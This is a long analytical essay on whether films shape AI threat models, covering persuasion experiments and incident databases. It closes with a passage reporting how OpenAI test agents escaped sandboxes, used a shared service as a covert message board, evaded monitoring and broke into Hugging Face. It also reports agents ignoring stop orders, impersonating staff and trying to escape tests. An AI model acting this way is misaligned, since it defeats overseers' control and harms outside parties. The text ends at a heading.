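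Auditors can also build a list of risks from their own cases. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) grew out of audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors, including systems that predict whether patients will deteriorate and systems that decide who gets housing first. Its most developed categories are the ones that came up repeatedly in those audits. Such a list is biased towards the sectors that hire auditors, but films are not an obvious cause of that bias.

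All this counts against the idea that engineers take tests directly from films such as *The Terminator*, but fiction could still influence them indirectly. Suppose someone writing a taxonomy adds a category for machine revolt after seeing a film, and ten teams adopt the taxonomy. All ten can truthfully say that their list came from a published source. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely challenged definitions of harm once a dataset had fixed them, so a category could easily stay in use after everyone has forgotten where it came from.

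Their sample also leaves out many of the people critics have in mind. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The recruiters looked for projects on language and excluded those centred on security exploits or writing code. Someone who tests whether an agent will resist shutdown might have answered quite differently. The companies' documents are also limited as evidence, because they present a method to the public and a company has little reason to mention that someone brought up science fiction in a meeting.

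A threat model can include a villain that doesn't come from fiction. Red teaming began in military war games, in which one group plays the enemy, and later spread to cybersecurity. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that AI testers inherited from this history the idea that a threat is a hostile person trying to break the system. In their view, this idea draws attention away from harms that need no attacker, such as a model that reinforces racial stereotypes. An outsider could easily mistake this focus on attackers for the influence of the evil-programming plot.

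A list of threats limits what testers can find, wherever it comes from. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and argue that the instructions implicitly restrict which harms testers can discover. It would therefore be useful to know where the lists came from. *Audit Cards* (2025) provides a checklist on which auditors record the threat models an evaluation addresses. With little extra effort, they could also record where each one came from while they still remember.

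Researchers could also ask engineers to list possible failures first and then ask what prompted each item, so that a question about films doesn't influence the list. They could compare countries too. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with the intelligent machines of Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. If childhood stories strongly affect threat models, Japanese and American engineers who work on similar systems should list noticeably different risks, although differences in law and training could produce the same result.

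## Experiments on how risk stories affect people

An engineer who says that a test came from a published taxonomy may have forgotten the film that made the category seem important. Experiments that randomly assign who sees a story avoid this problem because they don't rely on people knowing what influenced them. Some of the most useful experiments measure how easily people pick up false beliefs from fiction, though they have nothing to do with AI.

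### Learning from fiction

The film *U-571* (2000) shows Americans planning to capture an Enigma cipher machine from a German submarine. In reality, the British navy captured enough Enigma material to break the code. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, the psychologist Andrew Butler and colleagues had students watch clips from films like this one and read accurate texts on the same topics. Each clip agreed with its text on some points and contradicted it on others. A week later, the students took a test on the texts. According to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*, the study used 108 students and nine films.

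*Historical movies help students learn*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that watching a film clip that agreed with a text raised students' correct recall by about 50% compared with reading alone. When the clip contradicted the text, students gave the film's version as much as half the time. Reminding them beforehand that films can be inaccurate did not help, but telling them exactly which detail was wrong removed most or all of the effect. In a follow-up, *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, students who were asked to watch for errors picked up just as much misinformation as the others, and sometimes repeated an error even after spotting it.

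An engineer who says "I know *The Terminator* is only a film" is relying on the kind of general warning that failed. But engineers know much more about AI than most students know about Enigma, and this knowledge may work like a specific warning. For example, someone who has watched a model rewrite its own tests knows that a system can misbehave without becoming conscious.

Stories presented as fiction can also change beliefs. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave 81 people either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or a control story. Readers' beliefs shifted towards the false claims, and the shift was larger after two weeks. A common explanation is that people forget where they read a claim sooner than they forget the claim itself. If so, experiments that measure beliefs only immediately after a story may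 underestimate its influence.

The average effect is modest, though. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it. Exposure therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in beliefs (0.17 squared). *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies and found a weaker overall correlation of 0.063. In that analysis, audio and video stories had significant effects but printed ones did not, so experiments that ask people to read about AI may understate the effect of films.

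### Killer robots and Skynet

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction turns Americans against autonomous weapons, which campaigners for a ban call "killer robots". They published the experiment in 2018 and described it on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several of them featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the rest answered it afterwards.

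Across the whole sample, the reminder made no significant difference. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't either, which agrees with an earlier test by Carpenter. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

The link between viewing and opposition could have other causes, because people chose for themselves how much science fiction to watch. The extra effect of the reminder is better evidence because the order of the questions was random. However, it appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and small subgroups often produce chance results. If the effect is real, it matters for engineers because Dillon's interviews suggest that shared science fiction is part of the culture of AI research, so researchers may be more like the devoted viewers than like the average American. Even so, people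 can oppose a weapon without misjudging how it will fail. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used film images in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. Some saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, a murderous AI from the *Avengers* films. Others saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly-looking robots, or no pictures. The researchers varied the text independently of the pictures. Some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could mean the end of humanity, some both, and some neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (least support) to 4 (most).

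The film images had a significant effect only in combination with the text. Support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the film villains and read about the end of humanity to 2.70 among those who saw the voice assistants and read the hopeful sentence. The interaction between pictures and text accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support. A picture of Skynet may therefore strengthen a warning without frightening people by itself.

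Neither experiment compared people who knew these films with people who had never heard of them. Many participants had presumably known about killer robots for years, so one more reminder may add little to the existing effect. In that case, a film would seem harmless in an experiment even if it had shaped every participant's opinions.

### Extinction warnings and everyday harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the argument that talk of an AI takeover distracts people from ordinary harms. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Studies 1 and 3 recruited 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, and Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. The researchers ran all three between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance.

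Participants in the treatment groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The "capability" rating measured how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers worried that this question mixed two ideas, so from Study 2 they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after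 correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk slightly more seriously. The rise of 0.28 points is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. In Study 3, people who had read the alarming headlines still rated existential risks below immediate harms on both capability and likelihood.

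In the last three rows of the table, a negative figure would suggest that existential warnings crowded out other worries. The only negative figure comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After correction, this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would probably pass an uncorrected test by luck even if all the effects were zero. The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3. The best reading is that the headlines caused little or no crowding out, though the Study 2 result is an unexplained hint that they caused some.

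*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and took the result to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, the fear closest to the rebellion plot. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions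 about testing and control differed before and after, so part of the change may come from the questions.

Their main experiment, with another 718 people, compared ordinary explanations of AI with versions that described it in human terms, such as by saying that models "think". The wording made little or no difference. If that holds more generally, a phrase that makes a model sound like HAL is less likely to mislead engineers than an article that predicts disaster.

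### Having to choose

In the surveys by Hoes and Gilardi, people could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. A safety team can't add testing days as easily, so testing for one risk may leave less time for others.

Suppose a team divides 40 days of testing between takeover and ordinary faults in proportion to how worried it is about each, on a ten-point scale. It rates takeover at 2 and ordinary faults at 6, so they get 10 and 30 days. Then the team reads a frightening scenario and raises takeover to 4. It still rates ordinary faults at 6, but they now get only 24 days. A survey of the team's concerns would show no crowding out, even though ordinary faults have lost a fifth of their testing time.

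This loss is a mistake only if the extra days should not have gone to takeover. There would be no loss if the same scenario persuaded the company to pay for 50 days, because ordinary faults would keep their 30 and takeover would get the other 20. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

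Surveys can imitate scarcity by forcing people to choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

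Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. This makes it less likely that voters who fear a film-like catastrophe are pushing legislators towards the wrong risks. But the scores are relative and there was no control group, so we cannot tell whether the extinction messages moved people a little, not at all or in the wrong direction. The result also suits the strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public through everyday concerns.

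Experts' priorities also depend on how researchers ask about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of risks within their own expertise and then choose their top three concerns from all 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth as a top concern. Part of the gap may arise because experts could choose risks outside their own fields. Still, severity ratings alone would not have revealed these experts' top concerns.

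### From headlines to films, and from the public to engineers

Reading five headlines is different from watching a two-hour film. A headline makes a claim about the real world and may quote an expert, which could make it more persuasive than fiction, but a film has characters, music and a plot, and people may remember it for decades. No one seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to show some people *The Terminator* and others an unrelated film, then ask both groups to divide a fixed testing budget among AI risks.

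Recent experiments with stories about other subjects suggest that the audience's existing opinions matter. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI tool to create personal what-if stories about distant policy risks. The stories made the risks feel closer, but changed attitudes less reliably. Feeling close to a risk went with a larger difference in attitudes towards satellites than towards science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. This may be because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. If the same is true of AI, a story should influence a newcomer more than an engineer who has worked on safety for ten years.

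*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey of 111 AI experts, comes closest to testing how risk stories affect professionals. It randomly assigned each expert one of four readings: a discussion of AI alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article.

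Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A sample that small could easily miss a change like the one Hoes and Gilardi measured. About ten of the respondents (9.3%) were safety researchers, and before the reading they disagreed strongly with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

When the survey asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Recognizing an error in a film may not prevent someone from repeating it, since some of the students who spotted errors in history films later repeated them.

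## Incident records of deployed systems

An engineer who suspects that a film has influenced a threat model can check the model against what AI systems have actually done. Most of the material for this check comes from three public projects, which gather cases differently, so their totals measure different things.

### How the databases gather and sort cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports of the same event under a numbered incident. The editors accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By mid-November the incident numbers on its front page had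 reached 1828.

The OECD compiles its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor mostly with software. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

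That total includes events that harmed nobody. One entry is a public warning by China's minister of state security about foreign uses of AI, and another that the OECD logged the same week concerns AI agents in simulated environments. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) included only events in which AI had contributed to actual harm, and merged duplicates across the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor.

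The third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, and collects no cases of its own. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents so that the team could compare language models with people. The reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed at least that well with the verdicts the reviewers reached after discussion. That is reassuring about the software, but the reviewers' low agreement means that a ranking of incidents by severity deserves little weight.

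### Counts by harm and by cause

The tracker covered 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the number in each of the tracker's seven categories.

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
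| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as occurring before a system's release. Its incident timeline shows that the share classified as intentional and the share attributed to humans rather than AI both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. An earlier version of the repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 57% of 2025 incidents to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. Of the 426 malicious cases in that version, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

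Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) groups the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. About half (76) are scams, political manipulation, sexual images or other misuse of synthetic media. Another 19 are errors in formal records, such as invented citations in court filings, and 18 involve robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical machines. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, the group that would best fit a machine revolt.

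Each case counts as one incident, however serious it is. In one case, scammers used a fake picture of a missing puppy to get money from its owners. Another is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which reports implicated an AI targeting system. A team that divided its testing time in proportion to these counts would treat the two as equally important.

The leading cause also depends on whose incidents researchers count. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. They classed 796, or 42%, as system failures, twice the tracker's share. Their definition is broader because it includes false information and security vulnerabilities. Their sample also excludes incidents in which no listed company provided or deployed the AI, which presumably include many small frauds.

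### Systems that do not work

All three film plots depend on a machine that works extremely well. Skynet fights a world war, and Colossus outwits two governments. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to the same assumption in real debates about AI. They argue that deployed systems often don't work, but that scholars, journalists and policymakers skip this possibility and debate whether a system's values are right. For example, a debate about whether a hiring tool is fair may take for granted that it can identify good employees.

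They sort functionality failures into four groups, a taxonomy that the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces:

- **Impossible tasks.** No system could do what the seller promises. A likely example, which Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) mention in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, is a start-up's claim that its software can recognise paedophiles and poker players from their faces.
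- **Engineering failures.** The task is possible, but the developers made a mistake or left out a safety feature. In March 2026 a delivery robot in Chicago reportedly crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass.
- **Failures after release.** The system meets conditions or attackers that its developers did not prepare for. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away.
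- **Communication failures.** The seller exaggerates or misdescribes what the system can do. Observers suspected that "Zach", a remarkably capable medical AI in New Zealand, was really a person.

The sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases would also count as a functionality failure. A monitor for hostile intent would not have detected the problem, since the tool had no intentions. Of the stories, "Computers Don't Argue" is closest to this kind of failure, because its victim dies through clerical errors.

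Better technology has not made this argument obsolete. In the data of Allmendinger and colleagues, the number of system failures rose from 92 in 2016–19 to 378 in 2024–26, though wider use and more press coverage probably explain some of the increase. The MIT timeline shows that incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness made up a falling share of the total from 2021 to 2025. That share can fall even while the number of such incidents rises, if other kinds, such as fraud, grow faster.

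### One set of labels for films and failures

Scott and Yampolskiy wanted a scheme to cover both past failures and possible future ones, so they applied the same labels to accidents and films. The labels describe who suffered what kind of harm, how intentional it was, how hard it would have been to prevent, and when in the system's life the fault arose. A "negligent" failure is one that people did not foresee but could have. An "intentional" failure is deliberate but not malicious, and the people who caused it may have expected a better result.

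The examples include a real crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and the film *Her* (2013), in which virtual assistants form intimate relationships with many people.

| | Harm | Human intent | Prevention | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Physical | Negligent | Some difficulty | Testing |
| *The Terminator* | Physical, emotional, financial, social and cultural | Negligent and intentional | Great difficulty | Concept and operation |
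| *Colossus* | Mental, emotional, social and cultural | Negligent and intentional | Great difficulty | Concept and operation |
| *Her* | Emotional | Accidental | Great difficulty | Design |

The Uber crash and *The Terminator* both involve negligence, but their labels suggest different work for an engineer. Scott and Yampolskiy place the fault in both *The Terminator* and *Colossus* partly at the concept stage, where the question is whether to build such a system. Most of the real cases they label this way involve surveillance or censorship, where the technology did what its owners wanted. The fault in the Uber case arose in testing and would have been much easier to prevent.

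The scheme's label for intent covers only human intent, so it cannot be used to record that Skynet decided to attack. Anyone using the scheme to look for real rebellions would find none, even if many had occurred. Some of the coding is also debatable. *Colossus* gets no label for physical harm, although the computer has its programmers shot, and Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that their judgements of intent and preventability are partly subjective.

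About four fifths of the real failures that Scott and Yampolskiy coded were accidental or negligent, whereas the MIT tracker now classes about half of incidents as intentional. Scott and Yampolskiy chose their examples by hand, mostly from 2016 to 2019, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The difference does fit the tracker's trend, and the spread of tools that imitate faces and voices is a likely reason for it. A threat model based only on accidents from before 2019 would have missed many later incidents.

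### Ten incidents compared with the plots

Testing the plots directly requires asking what the machine did as well as what people intended. In the table below, a system acted against its operators if it broke an instruction or ignored an order to stop. "Partly" in the fourth column means that one system or supplier failed many people at once but, unlike a master computer, did not control everything.

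The cases of the boat, the email agent, the chatbot death, the fuel prices and the romance scam come from the AI Incident Database, and several of these remain allegations. The organisations responsible have publicly acknowledged the failures in the Dutch, ChatGPT, Grok and Replit cases.

| Case | Against its operators? | Did someone intend the harm? | One central machine? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
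| Dutch childcare benefits scandal (2010s) | No | No | Partly | Biased risk scores and harsh repayment rules |
| Uber crash (2018) | No | No | No | Software misjudged a pedestrian, and the safety driver was distracted |
| ChatGPT flatters its users (April 2025) | No | No | Partly | Training gave too much weight to users' immediate approval |
| Grok raises "white genocide" unprompted (May 2025) | No | Partly | Partly | Unauthorised change to its instructions |
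| US Navy drone vessel capsizes a support boat (June 2025) | No | No | No | A command sent by mistake |
| Replit agent deletes a live database (July 2025) | Yes | No | No | The agent had access to live data and ignored a freeze |
| OpenClaw agent tries to delete a user's emails (February 2026) | Yes | No | No | The agent probably lost an earlier instruction |
| Death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon (April 2026, alleged) | No | No | No | Chatbot reinforced suicidal thinking and did not intervene |
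| Fuel prices in California (from 2022, alleged) | No | Alleged | Partly | Competitors used the same pricing tool |
| Romance scam in Taiwan (indictments in 2026) | No | Yes | No | Criminals used voice-changing software |

These ten cases are not a random sample, so the number of "yes" entries can't be generalized to other cases. They are more useful for showing how each plot resembles a real failure and how it differs.

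#### Disobedience

The OpenClaw case looks most like the rebellion plot. OpenClaw is a program that lets an AI agent act on a person's computer and accounts. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, reported that her agent started deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop. She suspected that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation because her inbox was so large, and had lost her instruction to ask before acting. The Replit agent likewise broke a rule meant to protect the database.

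The films correctly show that a machine may ignore an order to stop. They are less helpful in explaining why, since neither case required a machine that wanted to survive or resented people. An engineer could reduce the risk in both cases by enforcing the limit outside the model. For example, an agent without permission to delete anything can't delete an inbox, even if it has forgotten its instructions.

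In other cases, the systems took more initiative. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, agents undergoing a safety evaluation in late October 2026 tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. In the most serious case of this kind, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, to do better on a test.

#### Villains

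The evil-programming plot fits more of the record, though usually in a less dramatic form. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that the romance scam defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million). The accused allegedly used existing voice-changing software to deceive people rather than building an evil machine, so aligning the software more closely with its users' wishes would have made the fraud easier.

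Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a closer match. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. As in *Metropolis*, a person altered a machine and it spread a message to the public. But we don't know that the person wanted to hurt anybody, and the remedy was ordinary control over who may change a product. The same control would have caught the secret change to the robots' formula in Capek's play.

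AI is also doing more of the work in deliberate attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks with confirmed or suspected use of AI, contains 289 cases from January 2023 to mid-November 2026. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and worked autonomously in 25. Semi-autonomous and autonomous cases together made up 13 of 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. The list depends on what security firms, AI companies and others publish, so some of the growth may come from closer attention. Still, a threat model in which a person supplies the motive and AI carries out most of the attack is much better supported than it was two years ago.

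#### Shared models and suppliers

No case in the table involves a computer that runs everything. The closest real danger is that many people depend on one system, which can fail them all in the same way. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in April 2025, the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. A single decision about training affected users around the world, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

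Atherton lists other failures of this type. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

Suppose that 1,000 clinics use AI to check prescriptions, and that each clinic's system fails on one day in 100. If the systems fail independently, about ten clinics have a problem on an average day, and more than 30 almost never do. If all the clinics use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, no clinic has a problem on 99 days out of 100, but all 1,000 do on the remaining day. Both cases average ten failures a day, but only the shared model's failure can overwhelm all the country's backup pharmacists at once.

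A clinic may get no warning of this because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, a provider can change an AI system without telling the organisations that use it. Switching off the shared model, the way people defeat the central machine in the films, would leave all 1,000 clinics without their check. A second system from another supplier, or staff who can still do the work themselves, would protect them better.

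A shared supplier can also cause harm when nothing breaks. In the California case, petrol stations allegedly used the same company's pricing software to coordinate higher prices. If the allegation is true, the software worked well for the stations, and drivers paid more as a result. Testing the software for errors would not reveal this harm, because it comes from competitors using the software together.

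### What the records leave out

#### Dependence on the press

A case normally enters these databases only if somebody writes about it. Of the 25 cases that Atherton files under political influence, 14 come from Kosovo, where he had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election and searched for earlier examples. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country. The number of incidents found also depends on the database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

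Incidents are hard to count even when the reporting is good. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists several unsettled questions, including whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. The OECD monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and according to its documentation, later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A long court case could therefore be recorded as several incidents.

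Stories may also influence the records. Scott and Yampolskiy describe a robot on the International Space Station that stopped obeying astronauts. They argue that the tempting comparison with HAL obscured the real risk of a computer failure in a critical place. If journalists prefer events that remind them of films, the databases will contain too many such events, and a film-based threat model will look more accurate than it is. For example, a humanoid robot that kicked a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang has its own entry, but an unnoticed scoring error that denies 500 people a job interview may never be recorded.

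Slow harms are especially easy to miss. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* applies to single incidents and does not capture harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Christiano's slow scenario, in which institutions gradually lose control over what matters, might produce no entry.

Early reports can also be wrong or incomplete about causes. Scott and Yampolskiy relied on a 2018 news report that Uber's software had dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her and was not designed to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. An engineer who read only the news report might have adjusted the threshold for false alarms and left the other faults in place.

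#### Hidden failures

Companies know about failures that never reach the public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse incident reports that developers keep to themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to securities filings, the companies involved reported only 33 (1.7%).

Undisclosed failures may resemble films more than the public ones do. Mills reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article from September 2026, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had tried to evade monitors, escape from secure test environments or get around other restrictions. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping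 was the only way to complete the task.

Public databases consist almost entirely of cases from after release, so they are a poor guide to how often models behave like this. Someone who read only the AI Incident Database would conclude that fraud is common and disobedience is rare, while someone who read only the companies' internal files might conclude the opposite. Neither reader could tell which does more damage, because the databases mostly record harms and the internal files mostly record attempts.

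#### No denominator

A system's risk is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use, but the databases record only the incidents. Suppose chatbots cause 100 reported incidents in a year with one billion conversations, and 200 in a year with four billion. The risk per conversation has halved even though the number of incidents has doubled. For the same reason, a list of robotaxi crashes cannot show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

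The OECD measures AI incidents as a share of all news about AI, and reports that this share has fallen. This corrects for the media's growing interest in AI but not for growth in use, because a company can double its number of customers without appearing in the news.

#### Rare and future events

A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% per year, the probability of getting through ten years without one would be about 90%. Even if the chance were 25% per year, that probability would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so ten years without a catastrophe can't firmly rule out a risk that high.

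The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, which is doubtful for a technology that changes quickly. Most of the incidents in the databases involve systems that could not have carried out a takeover even if someone had ordered them to. Their record is good evidence about fraud, false citations and careless agents, but engineers can't use it to predict how a much more capable system would behave.

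## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few real cases look so much like a film. The incident is also unusually well documented, because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning. We can therefore compare what happened with the explanation we would expect in a film.

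### From a note to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed-off computer environments that should have kept them away from the internet and each other. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI also gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied it.

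Agents had been misusing this service since the spring. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. Several people and monitoring systems detected signs of trouble over the next two months.

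| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal OpenAI team | None reported |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | An OpenAI monitoring tool | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | Crashed the service with heavy traffic | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Staff found an unauthorised user account, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
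| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It locked the agents out |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An OpenAI monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

The June responders knew agents were using the service as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders of incident response did not recognise the board's existence or significance when they dealt with the July crash.

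Agents built a new board on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

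The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service, then entered Hugging Face with login credentials that its users had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files there. Within hours, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board had joined in. They then ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

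Hugging Face spotted the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use a model they could run themselves.

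OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had been involved.

### Why the agents did it

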